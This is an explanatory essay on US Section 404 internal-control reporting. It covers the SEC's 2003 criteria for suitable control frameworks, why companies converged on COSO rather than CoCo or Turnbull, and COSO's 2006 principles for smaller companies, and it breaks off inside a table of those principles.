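Suppose that the company does not make the December comparison. Staff count all the drums in the warehouse on 31 December, but the invoices for the last four working days do not reach the ledger until January. The balance sheet includes the drums but omits the debt for them, so liabilities are $2.4 million too low and profit is $2.4 million too high, which is above the $2 million threshold. A delay of one day would produce an error of $600,000. If longer delays are reasonably possible and no other control would catch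 them, the missing comparison is a material weakness, even in a year when every invoice arrives on time.

The laboratory test is harder to classify. Its main purpose is to keep bad solvent out of production, which is an operations objective. But if the factory also relies on the test to find stock it can no longer sell at full price, a faulty test leaves that stock overvalued, so the auditor should treat the test as a control over valuation.

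Auditors had drawn a similar line before Section 404. *Consideration of Internal Control in a Financial Statement Audit*, the 1995 AICPA standard that adopted COSO's definition, treats controls over health and safety compliance and controls against using too much material in production as ordinarily outside the audit of the accounts. Controls over compliance with income tax law may fall inside, because the company needs them to calculate its tax charge. The accuracy of operating data may also matter, for example when an auditor uses the dock's record of tonnes received to check whether the purchases figure is plausible.

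### What the narrowing left out

Suppose that staff at the factory stop separating the acids from the solvents, and the next year a fire injures six workers and destroys $15 million of stock and equipment. The auditor's opinion on the earlier year was correct, because the accounts were reliable and the controls over them worked. If the company then records the loss and discloses the lawsuits properly, it can report effective ICFR for the year of the fire too. Shareholders have lost far more than they would have from a $2 million error in the stock figure, and they would have found no warning in the Section 404 reports. Even a plan for keeping the business running after such a fire is outside ICFR. The PCAOB reasoned that it does not affect the company's present ability to record and report transactions.

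The GAO had argued for a wider scope a decade before the SEC's rule. In its 1992 comments it also criticised COSO for not encouraging companies to evaluate their controls over compliance with laws and regulations, and for not recognising the important role external auditors could play. The dispute became public when the GAO sent its criticisms to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had cited COSO's work in proposed rules for banks. Donald Chapin, a senior GAO official, wrote that COSO's report "may actually encourage management to lessen its attention to internal controls".

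Robert May, COSO's chairman, replied that the GAO wanted public reporting on a wide range of controls but "that is not why COSO undertook this project". He thought COSO had achieved its aim of providing a common definition and a standard of measurement. The exchange appears in *The name of the GAO's game is more legislation*, an article from the Financial Executives Institute. The institute's account is partisan because it was one of COSO's sponsors and its members would have had to assess and defend any additional controls. Gaylen Larson, who chaired COSO's advisory council, said in the article that the GAO's real aim was to expand the external auditor's role. That may have been true, but it does not show that investors would have been worse off.

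Federal agencies already worked under a wider rule. The Integrity Act of 1982 required them to report every year to the President and Congress on whether their internal controls met the GAO's standards. The GAO (1999) set those standards for operations, financial reporting and legal compliance, and treated the safeguarding of assets as a subset of all three. Reporting on all of COSO's objectives is therefore possible. However, the GAO told Congress in *Internal Control* (1998) that although the Act had usefully focused managers' attention on internal control, control problems had continued.

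The case for adding legal compliance is stronger than the case for adding operations. Nobody outside a company decides how efficient its purchasing should be, but regulations specify how it must label a drum of acid, so an auditor would have an outside standard. She would still have no equivalent of materiality. If 40 of 10,000 drums carry the wrong label, she has no accepted threshold for deciding whether the control has failed, or for weighing those 40 drums against one missing fire door. Someone would have to set such thresholds for each body of law before auditors could give a single opinion on compliance, and companies would have to pay for the testing. The commenters who wanted a wider scope were right about which risks could hurt investors most, but in 2003 auditors had such thresholds only for the accounts.

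## Testing whether a framework is suitable, as the SEC did in 2003

An auditor can use accounting rules and a materiality figure to decide which errors matter. But both the auditor and management need a control framework to judge how closely a board should watch its finance director, or how much monitoring is enough. Management chooses the framework, and a company with weak controls would have an incentive to choose an undemanding one, so the SEC's 2003 rules set conditions that any framework has to meet.

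Management must use "a suitable, recognized control framework" from a body that has followed due process, meaning that outsiders can read a draft and object before the text becomes final. The SEC specified that due process includes distributing the framework broadly for public comment. The framework must also have the four attributes of suitable criteria.

| Condition | A framework that would fail it |
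|---|---|
| The body followed due process, including public comment | A control manual that an accounting firm writes for its own clients and never publishes in draft |
| The framework is free from bias | A trade association's checklist that leaves out every control its members find expensive |
| It permits reasonably consistent measurement | One sentence telling companies to have "appropriate" controls |
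| It omits nothing that would change the conclusion | A list that covers payments and receipts but ignores the estimates a company makes at year end |
| It is relevant to controls over financial reporting | A standard for the quality of goods leaving a factory |

### From a definition to a framework

The SEC's draft rules of October 2002 did not include this test. They relied on the AICPA's auditing standard AU 319, which had no measure of effectiveness. They also left the contents of the report largely to management. The SEC asked commenters whether it should set specific criteria for the evaluation, and everyone who answered said it should.

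Two associations of community bankers were content with the definition in AU 319, which bank regulators had already adopted. Of those who wanted evaluation criteria, several asked the SEC to require COSO's framework, or at least to declare it suitable. Others asked only that management use suitable criteria from a group that follows due process. The SEC adopted the more general requirement and declared that COSO's framework met it.

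The SEC declared the framework suitable in a single sentence, writing that it "satisfies our criteria" and that management may use it. The SEC listed the four attributes after that sentence, but did not compare COSO's text with them or describe how COSO had consulted the public. It mentioned the GAO's old objections elsewhere, to explain its own clause on safeguarding assets.

The SEC also explained that it did not make COSO compulsory because other countries, including Canada and Britain, had their own frameworks, which it also accepted, and because someone might develop another in the United States. It expected standard, publicly available measures to improve the reports and help investors compare companies. Still, declaring COSO suitable gave it an advantage. A company that names COSO does not have to defend its choice, while one that names an unfamiliar framework may have to persuade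 its auditor, and perhaps the SEC, that the framework meets every condition.

The SEC also set the threshold for effectiveness itself. Commenters on that point agreed that a material weakness should rule out a favourable conclusion, and the SEC adopted the rule. It refused to accept a statement that nothing had come to management's attention to suggest that the controls were ineffective. A manager could truthfully sign such a statement after barely looking at the controls. To state positively that they are effective, the manager has to compare them with a set of criteria.

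### The auditing standard behind the test

The SEC took the four attributes from paragraph 24 of the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, the general standard for attestation engagements. The AICPA wrote AT 101, which took effect in 2001. In April 2003 the newly created PCAOB adopted the AICPA's existing standards on an interim basis, including AT 101 and *AT Section 501*, which covered examinations of internal control and required practitioners to follow the general standards in AT 101.

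AT 101 lists the attributes of suitable criteria as objectivity, measurability, completeness and relevance. A practitioner may accept an engagement only if she has reason to believe she can evaluate the subject matter against criteria that are suitable and available to users. The Journal of Accountancy explained when the standard was new that she should decline the work if the criteria are unsuitable.

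Under AT 101, practitioners should ordinarily accept criteria from a group of experts that follows due process and exposes its drafts to public comment. Criteria from anyone else, including the client, can still qualify if the practitioner finds that they have the four attributes. The SEC kept the four attributes but also made due process a requirement. If a university research group published a control framework that had all four attributes without first asking for public comment, a practitioner could use it in an ordinary attestation under AT 101, but management could not use it under Section 404.

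Under AT 101, a vague framework with an impeccable public process would also start with a presumption in its favour, which the SEC's wording does not provide. Yet the SEC seems to have given COSO something close to that presumption, since it accepted the framework without discussing the attributes. The SEC approved the framework using a test from AT 101, which was written by the AICPA, one of COSO's five sponsors.

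That history means the SEC's approval was less independent than it looks, and a reader who wants reasons for it has to work them out. The test's attributes are still sensible, and anyone can apply them.

More than one framework can be suitable for the same subject. AT 101 gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by whether it resolves every complaint to the customer's satisfaction, and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers, resolves all 50 of their complaints, and gets repeat purchases from only 200 of them in that time. It does very well on the first measure and poorly on the second, yet both measures may be suitable. Because the choice of framework can change the result, the SEC requires management to name the one it used.

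### The test outside Section 404

Public-company audits and other attestations now come under separate standards. The PCAOB still publishes AT 101, while the AICPA (2026) applies its own attestation standards to "nonissuers", broadly the organisations outside the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's reporting rules. Within the AICPA's standards, AT-C 105 covers every attestation engagement, as AT 101 once did for everyone. Attestations still require suitable criteria. Linford & Co's *Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement*, a guide from an audit firm, describes them as essential to current reports on the controls of companies that provide services to other businesses.

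The AICPA proposed a revision of AT-C 105 in February 2026. Accountants increasingly attest to information about sustainability, digital assets and cybersecurity, for which the existing standards give limited guidance. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) reports that 73 percent of the S&P 500 companies that published sustainability information in 2023 obtained outside assurance on at least part of it. The proposed standards would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029. Twenty-three organisations and individuals responded by the deadline of 30 June 2026, according to the AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026).

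At least two respondents discussed criteria, but in commenting on AT-C 105, neither questioned what makes criteria suitable. The GAO (2026) found a faulty cross-reference in the guidance on what to do when only some readers can see the criteria. The accounting firm RSM, in its answers on the AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026), asked when an accountant should describe a subject matter as "in accordance with" criteria and when as "based on" them. RSM suggested "in accordance with" for criteria that the responsible party is expected to follow, and "based on" for criteria that the party uses as a framework for preparing something.

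COSO's 1992 framework does not prescribe a particular set of controls, so a company's controls cannot break it in the way that its accounts can break an accounting rule. Auditors of public companies therefore write that a company maintained effective control over financial reporting "based on" COSO's criteria. That conclusion depends on the auditor's judgement, guided by the criteria, so it is especially important that the criteria allow consistent measurement.

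### Applying the conditions to COSO

COSO's 1992 framework meets the due-process condition as the SEC worded it. COSO circulated a draft in 1991 and apparently reduced the number of components after receiving outside comments. Consultation did not settle every important objection, as the GAO's later dispute with COSO over safeguarding showed, but the SEC's condition requires a body only to invite objections.

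Freedom from bias is harder to assess, because a framework may favour one conclusion without anyone intending it. COSO does not obviously protect management, as a framework that examined only clerks would. It treats the integrity of senior executives and the independence of the board as part of the control environment, so an auditor can use it to conclude that the chief executive is the company's main problem.

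The 1992 COSO text leaves much to the evaluator's judgment, and management evaluates first. If a company has no formal procedure for assessing risks but its managers talk about risks over lunch, management will be inclined to call this informal risk assessment. The auditor may think the component is missing, but no sentence in the text settles the matter. The bias comes from the person who applies the criteria, though loose criteria do little to restrain it. COSO therefore meets the SEC's requirement that a framework be free from bias, but a more precise text would meet it more clearly.

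COSO comes closest to failing the condition of consistent measurement. Under AT 101, competent people who use the same criterion should ordinarily obtain "materially similar measurements". The standard bars engagements whose criteria are too subjective or vague for that. It allows for some disagreement among practitioners, and for a wider range of reasonable answers with soft information such as forecasts than with hard data such as an investment fund's past return.

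COSO covers some controls that auditors can assess almost objectively and others that depend much more on judgment. If a clerk is supposed to compare invoices with delivery notes, two auditors who examine the same 60 invoices should find the same number without a delivery note. If the auditors assess whether managers set a good example, they may interview the same people and come away with different impressions. COSO itself called the conclusion on effectiveness subjective, but AT 101 rules out criteria only when they are so subjective that similar results are not ordinarily possible.

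The SEC's pass mark makes this condition easier to meet, because auditors do not need to agree on exactly how weak a company's controls are. At the factory where an error of $2 million is material, one auditor might think a flaw could let through an error of $3 million and another might think $7 million. Both will report a material weakness if such errors are reasonably possible. If they estimate $1.8 million and $2.2 million for a different flaw, they may reach opposite conclusions. Disagreement therefore does the most harm near the threshold. We cannot learn from the framework's wording how often auditors disagree there, because that depends on how they behave.

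AT 101 requires reasonably consistent measurements, "qualitative or quantitative", but the SEC wrote "qualitative and quantitative". Read literally, the SEC's wording requires a framework to support both kinds, and COSO's 1992 framework provides no numerical scale for any component. The SEC approved COSO in the same passage, so it can hardly have meant that. The quantities come from materiality, which is not part of the framework.

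COSO meets the completeness test only with help from other texts. A framework should contain every factor that would change the conclusion, but an evaluator using COSO must look elsewhere for the size of error that matters and the accounting rules that define an error. The SEC also listed matters that management's assessment must cover, including controls over unusual transactions, the choice of accounting policies, and the prevention and detection of fraud. An evaluator who worked through COSO's five components might or might not consider these matters.

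A software company might sign one very large contract in December and record all the revenue at once, when accounting rules require it to spread the revenue over three years. Its ordinary invoicing controls could work perfectly, and the error would still occur because nobody with the right training reviewed the accounting for an unusual contract. The SEC's list explicitly identifies that risk for management. The reasonable test of completeness is whether the framework, the SEC's rules, the accounting principles and the materiality threshold together cover the relevant factors, and COSO is sufficient by that standard.

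Relevance is the requirement COSO meets most easily. Two of its three categories of objective fall outside Section 404, but the evaluator can use only the financial reporting category. The international assurance framework, as summarised by ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, defines relevant criteria as those that contribute to conclusions that help the intended users make decisions. A conclusion under COSO helps a lender decide whether to trust a borrower's accounts. It does not help a shareholder worried about a factory fire, but that gap comes from the SEC's choice of subject matter and would remain under any framework.

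### The case for relying on a private body

The SEC had little time to write its own framework. It published the rules in June 2003 and at first required larger companies to report for fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2004. COSO's framework had taken five years, from the Treadway Commission's recommendation in 1987 to publication in 1992. A new government framework would probably have arrived late, and companies would have spent the first years learning its vocabulary.

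By 2003, auditors had been using COSO's definition of internal control to plan their work for eight years, and bank regulators had adopted it too. The people who drafted and reviewed the framework also knew how companies process transactions and where those processes fail, which was less common knowledge at a securities regulator.

A shared framework also makes reports easier to compare. Of the 17 commenters on management's report, nine asked the SEC for guidance on what the report should cover or for common standards or objectives, because they thought consistency would help investors. The SEC did not require uniformity, but it came about because nearly all companies chose COSO. If a bank and a mining company both report effective controls under COSO, an investor knows that both managements claim to have met the same general criteria and found no material weakness, but not which company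 has the stronger controls.

The SEC also kept several decisions for itself. It defined internal control over financial reporting, set the threshold for judging it effective, and required evidence, including documentation, to support the assessment. It warned that asking employees questions would generally not be enough on its own. COSO supplied the description of a control system's components. If that description became unacceptable, the SEC could change its rules and stop accepting it.

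### The case against

COSO's sponsors include no investors' group, though their interests differ. Finance chiefs want fewer controls to document, while auditors may earn more if there are more controls to test. These competing interests offer some protection against a framework that serves only one group. But both groups benefit from criteria that leave room for judgement, because neither wants a regulator to be able to prove easily, after a scandal, that a control fell short. Investors might prefer criteria that leave less room for judgement.

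Some of the organisations that supported COSO in 2003 had a stake in it. The SEC named the Institute of Internal Auditors, a COSO sponsor, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the successor to the firm that wrote the framework, among the commenters who wanted the rules to take their definition from COSO. It also listed the institute among those who found AU 319 acceptable. The American Bar Association's committees and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta had no such connection and agreed with the argument, so these ties do not discredit it.

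Copyright raises a smaller difficulty. COSO owns the framework and sells the full text, though it gives away the executive summary. Under AT 101, public availability is one way to make criteria available to users, and a book on sale meets that condition. An investor who wants to know what "effective" means in an annual report may still have to buy the book. Most investors will never try to find out, but students, journalists and small companies have an interest in reading the criteria for free.

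Lack of oversight is the more serious objection. The PCAOB needs the SEC's approval to change an auditing standard, but COSO can change the criteria that auditors apply under those standards without anyone's approval. The SEC accepted the 1992 framework in 2003. When COSO replaced that framework in 2013, nearly all US public companies moved to the new version, although the SEC never voted on it. COSO could relax the criteria in a future revision without an SEC vote, and the SEC could respond only afterward, if it noticed the problem.

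### What Congress required of the accounting standard-setter

Congress had considered a similar problem in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act itself. The SEC has long relied on a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), to write accounting principles. Section 108 of the Act allows the SEC to recognise a private body's principles as generally accepted only if the body meets a set of conditions:

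- It has a board of trustees, or an equivalent, that serves the public interest. Most of the trustees must have had no association with a registered public accounting firm during their service or in the two years before it.
- It draws its funding from fees that the Act imposes on public companies, so it does not depend on donations from the companies and firms that use its standards.
- It has procedures for considering new accounting problems promptly and deciding on changes by majority vote.
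- It considers the need to keep its standards current, and how far agreement with international standards would serve investors.

The SEC must also decide that the standard-setting body can do the work. The body must submit an annual report, with audited financial statements, to the SEC and the public. In April 2003 the SEC issued a policy statement that examined the FASB against these conditions and reaffirmed its status, and two months later it approved COSO in one sentence.

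COSO would not meet the conditions on trustees and funding. Representatives of its sponsors sit on its board, and no statute limits how many of them may come from accounting firms. Its funding comes from its sponsors and sales of its publications, not from a public fee. It also does not have to submit an annual report to the SEC.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the SEC, because Section 108 covers accounting principles and Congress set no equivalent conditions for control frameworks. Companies must follow the FASB's principles, but they may choose a suitable framework other than COSO's. That choice is mostly theoretical, however, because nearly every company uses COSO's. The SEC could have accepted COSO's framework in 2003 and still asked COSO to notify it before changing the text, or to publish a response to significant comments. Those conditions would have been a small burden on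 COSO and would have kept the SEC better informed about the criteria its own rule depends on.

### A draft that COSO withdrew

In 2025 COSO tried to extend its work to corporate governance, the way a board directs and oversees a company, and the attempt put its public comment process under pressure. COSO (2025) released a draft Corporate Governance Framework with the National Association of Corporate Directors on 27 May and invited comments until 11 July. PwC was the lead author, as its predecessor had been for the 1992 internal control framework.

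A group of organisations soon asked for 60 more days to comment. Their *Joint Letter Requesting Extension of Comment Period to COSO Corporate Governance Framework* (2025) also objected to the draft's points of focus, the characteristics COSO lists to help users judge whether they have met a principle. Companies were supposedly free to choose which of these to adopt, but the signatories complained that COSO had repeatedly worded them as commands, or as statements of fact that did not match actual practice. COSO moved the deadline to 12 September. On 16 July it withdrew the draft, according to the law firm Goodwin's *COSO Withdraws Proposed Corporate Governance Framework* (2025) and Morrison's *COSO Withdraws Draft Corporate Governance Framework* (2025).

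Compliance Week's *COSO withdraws draft corporate governance framework due to “shifting” regulations* reports that COSO gave two reasons for withdrawing the draft. It had received extensive feedback, and a new federal law had significantly changed corporate reporting and planning requirements. COSO's statement did not make clear how much each reason mattered. Radical Compliance's *COSO Yanks Draft Governance Framework*, a commentary on a compliance blog, called the statement "short and rather cryptic".

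The withdrawal is evidence that comments on a COSO draft can matter, since COSO did not finalise the text despite the objections. It is less clear whose comments mattered. Morrison was writing for the Society for Corporate Governance, which had joined the request for more time and sent COSO substantive criticism. The joint letter also came from the side of organisations the framework would have applied to. Investors who liked the draft and planned to comment in August lost their chance, because COSO withdrew it 58 days before the extended deadline.

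Morrison expected COSO and the directors' association to produce a revised draft later. The withdrawal did not affect Section 404 reports, because the internal control framework remained in force. It does reveal a gap in the SEC's due-process condition, which covers the invitation to comment but leaves the body to decide what to do with the responses. If COSO had published the governance framework unchanged in September without reading any of the letters, it would still have met the requirement to distribute a draft broadly for public comment.

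## Choosing among COSO, CoCo and Turnbull

In 2003, a company preparing for Section 404 could choose among at least three frameworks. The SEC approved COSO's in the text of its rules and, in a footnote, named Canada's CoCo guidance and Britain's Turnbull guidance as other suitable frameworks. Nearly all US companies used COSO's, although CoCo had a numbered list of criteria, which the 1992 COSO text lacked.

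### CoCo's twenty criteria

The Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants published *Guidance on Control* in 1995. It is known as CoCo, after the institute's Criteria of Control Board, which wrote it. CoCo defines control as the elements of an organisation, including its resources, systems, processes, culture, structure and tasks, that together support people in achieving the organisation's objectives. This definition is wider than COSO's, which describes control as a process that gives assurance, and it puts more weight on the staff who do the work.

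The four groups of criteria follow from the idea of one person doing one task. She needs to know what the task is for, want to do it properly, have the means to do it, and learn from the result. The twenty criteria appear in full in the Institute of Management Accountants' *A Global Perspective on Assessing Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2006), a discussion paper for the SEC:

- Purpose has five criteria. An organisation should set and communicate objectives, assess the significant risks to them, and have policies that show people what it expects and how far they are free to act. It should also make plans, and include measurable targets in its plans and objectives. For example, sales staff should know how large a discount they may offer without asking a manager.
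- Commitment has four. People should share and practise ethical values, and personnel policies should fit those values and the objectives. Authority and responsibility should be clear, and there should be enough mutual trust for information to flow. A company fails on personnel policy if its code of conduct demands honesty but its bonuses reward whoever reports the highest sales.
- Capability has five. People should have the necessary knowledge, skills and tools, and should receive relevant information in time. Communication should support the organisation's values and objectives, departments should coordinate their decisions, and control activities should be an integral part of the organisation. For example, the sales office should check with the warehouse before it promises a delivery date.
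- Monitoring and learning has six. The organisation should watch for changes that affect its objectives or controls, compare performance with targets, and challenge the assumptions behind its systems. It should reassess its information needs, follow up to see that changes happen, and have management periodically assess control and report the results. A retailer that assumes customers will return 2 percent of its goods should check that figure from time to time.

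The institute added *Guidance on Assessing Control*, the volume the SEC named, in 1999. Canada's securities regulators at first planned to follow the American rules closely, but in March 2006 they dropped the requirement for an auditor's report on controls. Their 2008 rules for management still listed CoCo as an acceptable framework, along with COSO and Turnbull. CoCo never had a revision comparable to COSO's in 2013.

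### Turnbull and the board's review

The Turnbull guidance is named after Nigel Turnbull, who chaired the group that wrote it. ICAEW published it in 1999 to help directors of listed companies apply the Combined Code, Britain's corporate governance code. The Financial Reporting Council, which oversees the code, revised the guidance in 2005 as *Internal Control: Revised Guidance for Directors on the Combined Code*.

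Under Turnbull, the board starts with the company's risks. It considers how serious and likely they are, which ones it is willing to accept, how far the company can reduce them, and whether each control is worth its cost. Management then runs the controls and reports to the board, which must form its own view of them at least once a year. The review covers operations and legal compliance as well as the accounts, so a factory that stores acids beside solvents has a control problem under Turnbull but not under Section 404.

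The Financial Reporting Council's *Review of the Turnbull Guidance on Internal Control* (2005) found strong support for this breadth. The evidence included a Deloitte study of major losses in shareholder value between 1994 and 2003, in which accounting problems were not among the more significant causes of the largest falls.

However, the board did not have to tell shareholders whether the controls were effective. It had to disclose that the company had a continuing process for managing significant risks, summarise how it had reviewed the controls and, from 2005, confirm that the company was remedying any significant failings. One respondent to the review warned that publishing a conclusion could raise false expectations, invite lawsuits and make staff less frank about problems. PwC observed that the Americans had needed extensive detailed guidance for financial controls alone, and that Britain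 would need far more to cover every material risk in a similar way.

Most investors who responded called these statements "boilerplate", although some thought that having to write one made boards take the subject more seriously. Even so, Accountancy Age's *No section 404 in the UK* reports that the council's chief executive, Paul Boyle, saw no sign that investors wanted their money spent on copying Sarbanes-Oxley.

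The SEC let a foreign company assess its controls under a home-country framework that required no conclusion about their effectiveness, but the company still had to state whether they were effective. In December 2004, eighteen months after the SEC issued its rules, the UK's Financial Reporting Council published a guide to using Turnbull for this assessment.

The 2005 wording created a new difficulty for British companies that also reported to the SEC. The CFO's *Work to do with Turnbull 2* warned that if a board said it was dealing with significant failings, the SEC might infer that the company had undisclosed material weaknesses. The two terms differ in meaning, since a significant failing may concern factory safety. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland had objected that such phrases were "highly subjective", according to Accountancy Age's *Updated Turnbull guidance released*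 (2005), but the council said the vast majority of respondents agreed with its proposals.

The council later replaced Turnbull with broader guidance on risk, which ICAEW records it put out for consultation in November 2013. Britain then moved closer to the American position. Its 2024 governance code asks boards to declare whether their material controls were effective, for financial years beginning in 2026 or later. Companies may still depart from the code if they explain why, and it does not require an auditor to attest to the declaration.

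### Eleven machines under three frameworks

Suppose a company makes packaging machines and may record a sale only when the customer receives the machine. Its sales staff earn a bonus on the sales recorded by 31 December. In the last week of the year they mark eleven machines as delivered that are still at a haulier's depot. Stocktakers do not notice because the machines have left the factory. Each machine sells for $500,000 and costs $300,000 to make, so the company overstates revenue by $5.5 million and profit by $2.2 million. Both errors are material, since an error of $2 million would be.

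| What the assessor examines | COSO (1992) | CoCo | Turnbull |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bonus | Do sales targets put staff under pressure to misreport? | Does the bonus fit the company's ethical values? | Does the reward system support internal control? |
| The false delivery dates | Does someone outside sales compare December's sales with customers' receipts? | Do sales staff know when a sale counts, and do they coordinate with the shipping department? | Has the board identified early recording of sales as a significant risk, and does it receive reports on the controls? |
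| A clerk who has doubts | Can she report them to someone other than her boss? | Is there enough trust for her to speak up? | Does the company have an established channel for reporting improprieties? |
| The aftermath | Which components were missing or not functioning? | Did anyone challenge the assumption that sales staff report deliveries honestly? | How did the failure arise, and must management change its processes? |

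The questions overlap heavily because the texts are related. The questions in Turnbull's appendix fall under headings taken from COSO's components, and at least seven of them closely follow CoCo's criteria. One is whether employees know "the scope of their freedom to act", a phrase that appears in CoCo's criterion on policies.

The frameworks still differ in where the assessor starts and who sets the standard. An assessor using COSO for Section 404 would probably first find that nobody compared sales with receipts. Under CoCo, she would look early at what the salespeople understood and what the company rewarded. She would have to read the criteria together, because the sales target meets the criterion on measurable targets but also gives staff a reason to record sales early. Under Turnbull, directors could decide that the risk was small enough to accept without another control.

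The directors would not have that freedom in a report to the SEC. The SEC's threshold applies whichever of the three frameworks management names, so if no other control would have caught the error, the company has a material weakness. In this case the choice of framework affects only how the assessor reaches that conclusion.

### Why companies chose COSO

COSO led because it was familiar. US auditors already used its definition of internal control, whereas a finance director who chose CoCo would have had to explain a Canadian framework to her staff, audit committee and auditor.

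Familiarity did not make COSO easy to apply. A study by Parveen Gupta for the Institute of Management Accountants asked practitioners how far they could use the 1992 framework to reach a reliable pass-or-fail conclusion on financial reporting controls. Of the 327 who answered, 22 percent said to a large extent, 18 percent to a moderate extent and 50 percent to some extent. Only 2 percent said it was not possible at all, and the rest were uncertain. The institute is one of COSO's sponsors, so it had little reason to publicise the framework's faults. But the discussion paper that reported the results was written mainly by Tim Leech, who had developed a competing control model and software based on it.

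The PCAOB strengthened COSO's position in March 2004, when it adopted Auditing Standard No. 2. It based the standard's directions on COSO's framework because it considered that framework suitable and available. Auditors could use another framework if it covered COSO's general themes, but they would have to adapt the directions themselves.

In practice, many managers also worked from the auditors' standard. In Gupta's study, 62 percent of nearly 400 respondents said that Auditing Standard No. 2 had guided their assessments, and 38 percent said COSO's framework had. These figures cover the text respondents worked from, not the framework their companies named in their reports, and they suggest that many companies named COSO while relying mainly on the PCAOB's instructions. The standard cannot explain COSO's early lead, because the PCAOB issued it nine months after the SEC's rules and chose the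 framework that most companies already expected to use.

The PCAOB also requires the auditor to use the same framework as management. If management used CoCo and the auditor used COSO, a reader could not tell whether a disagreement came from the controls or the criteria. The rule formally leaves the choice to management. BP, for example, named Turnbull in its Section 404 reports for several years, and its auditor, Ernst & Young, used Turnbull too.

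The same rule makes an unusual choice expensive. Suppose an audit firm spends $600,000 preparing training and test programmes for COSO and uses them at 300 companies, or $2,000 per company. If one more client chooses CoCo and the firm spends $100,000 preparing for it, preparation for that client costs fifty times as much. The firm could try to recover the money through its fee or urge the client to reconsider. CoCo would have had the same advantage if 300 companies had chosen it first, so the rule explains why companies converged on one framework but not why that framework was COSO.

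Comparability is a weaker explanation, because it benefits investors across the market while each company pays for its own assessment. Investors do not seem to have pressed companies hard on internal control either. In a poll for the Financial Reporting Council, more than 80 percent of the British directors who met investors said that the subject rarely or never came up. American investors may have been more attentive, since American companies' reports included a conclusion on whether controls were effective.

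The evidence best fits the explanation that companies chose COSO to avoid the cost of being an exception. A British company with a US listing already had to review its controls under Turnbull at home. The Institute of Internal Auditors asked the council for some harmonisation, so that such companies would not have to carry out two reviews of "diametrically opposed styles". Using Turnbull for both could save these companies some work, which helps explain why BP used it. A US company would have paid the extra cost of using Turnbull without that saving. If companies had chosen COSO simply because it described internal control best, a large British company would have had the same reason to use it.

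### Were CoCo's criteria easier to test?

CoCo's list gave assessors an advantage because each criterion is a single sentence. An assessor can record the evidence for each one and say whether the company meets it. If two assessors disagree, they can identify which criterion they judged differently, whereas under the 1992 COSO text they may disagree about risk assessment without knowing which part of it they disagree on.

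The advantage varies by criterion. Management's periodic assessment of control leaves a report that anyone can read. Mutual trust is much harder to judge. If a survey finds that 70 percent of the sales staff trust their managers, the criterion provides no basis for deciding whether that is enough. The Canadian institute itself held that a suitable framework must be understandable, so that users do not interpret it in significantly different ways. The criterion on trust comes close to failing that test.

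The list also has no rule for combining results across the criteria. An assessor who finds that a company meets nineteen criteria and fails the one on ethical values still has to decide whether its control is effective. As with COSO, she would also have to take the materiality threshold from elsewhere. At the packaging company, the easiest test would be whether anyone compared recorded sales with customers' receipts. No framework on the SEC's list requires that control, and she would find it by working backwards from the revenue figure.

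CoCo therefore made assessments easier to organise, but probably did little to settle the hardest judgements. Companies could also get a list without abandoning COSO. The Institute of Management Accountants broke COSO's 1992 text into separate statements in its discussion paper, and COSO published twenty principles for smaller companies in 2006, eleven years after CoCo's twenty criteria.

COSO's success shows that auditors and companies may settle on criteria for reasons that have little to do with how well the criteria work. The law created a sudden demand for criteria in 2002, when COSO already had a place in US auditing, and each company that chose COSO made it cheaper for the next to do so. The SEC was still encouraging the development of alternative frameworks in 2006, but by then companies had spent heavily on complying under the existing arrangements. The agency had a better opportunity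 to influence the choice in June 2003, before any company had filed a report, but it approved all three texts without publishing a comparison.

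## Making the principles testable for smaller companies

Companies began reporting under Section 404 in 2004. At an SEC public discussion in April 2005, participants said the reports had made managers pay more attention to financial controls, but that some of the cost was unnecessary. They blamed over-cautious readings of the rules and the demands of Auditing Standard No. 2. In April 2006 an advisory committee to the SEC reported that smaller companies bore the highest costs relative to their revenue.

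### What the first audits exposed

The committee named three traits that set smaller companies apart:

- They have few staff, so they struggle to give conflicting duties to different people.
- Their top managers supervise more of the work directly, which makes it easier for them to override controls.
- They change quickly and have few settled, well-documented processes.

Each trait removes something an auditor normally relies on. At a large company, she can check that different people approve and record a payment, and she can read the procedure they should follow. At a company with forty employees, she may find one person doing both jobs, a founder who can change any entry, and no written procedure. In 1992, COSO advised the owner of a small business to look through the paid cheques, but it did not say how much this review makes up for the lack of separate duties.

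Managers had largely followed Auditing Standard No. 2 instead because, as the GAO found in 2006, nobody had written guidance for them.

The committee recommended exempting some smaller companies, wholly or in part, until someone developed a framework that recognised their characteristics. In a letter to the SEC, COSO (2006) replied that neither a different framework nor an exemption would remove the risks. It cited a study, which it had sponsored, of companies that the SEC had pursued for fraudulent reporting between 1987 and 1997. Most were small, and the chief executive was involved in 72 percent of the cases. The study shows that chief executives overriding controls was a real danger, but it cannot show how common fraud is at small companies because it covered only companies that the SEC had caught.

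### Twenty principles and the layers beneath them

COSO had been working on guidance for smaller companies since January 2005, at the request of the SEC's chief accountant. COSO did not intend to lower the standard. Cydney Posner, writing for the law firm Cooley, recalled that it responded by announcing that there was no such thing as "COSO-lite", and then published a 207-page draft. The draft drew 175 comment letters, many from people who wanted something shorter. According to Accounting Today's *COSO issues new guidance on SOX for small companies*, COSO then cut its list of principles from 26 to 20 and split the text into three volumes.

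PwC wrote the final version, *Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2006), for COSO. It has an executive summary for directors and senior managers, a main volume of guidance that sets out the twenty principles, and a volume of illustrative evaluation tools. COSO drew the principles from the five components of the 1992 framework.

| Component | Subjects of the principles |
|---|---|
| Control environment | 1. Integrity and ethical values; 2. Board of directors; 3. Management's philosophy and operating style; 4. Organisational structure; 5. Competence in financial reporting; 6. Authority and responsibility; 7. Human resources |
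| Risk assessment | 8. Financial reporting objectives; 9. Financial reporting risks; 10. Fraud risk |
| Control activities | 11. Integration with risk assessment; 12. Selection and development of control activities; 13. Policies and procedures; 14. Information technology |
| Information and communication | 15. Financial reporting information; 16. Internal control information; 17. Internal communication; 18. External communication |
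| Monitoring | 19. Ongoing and separate evaluations; 20. Reporting deficiencies |

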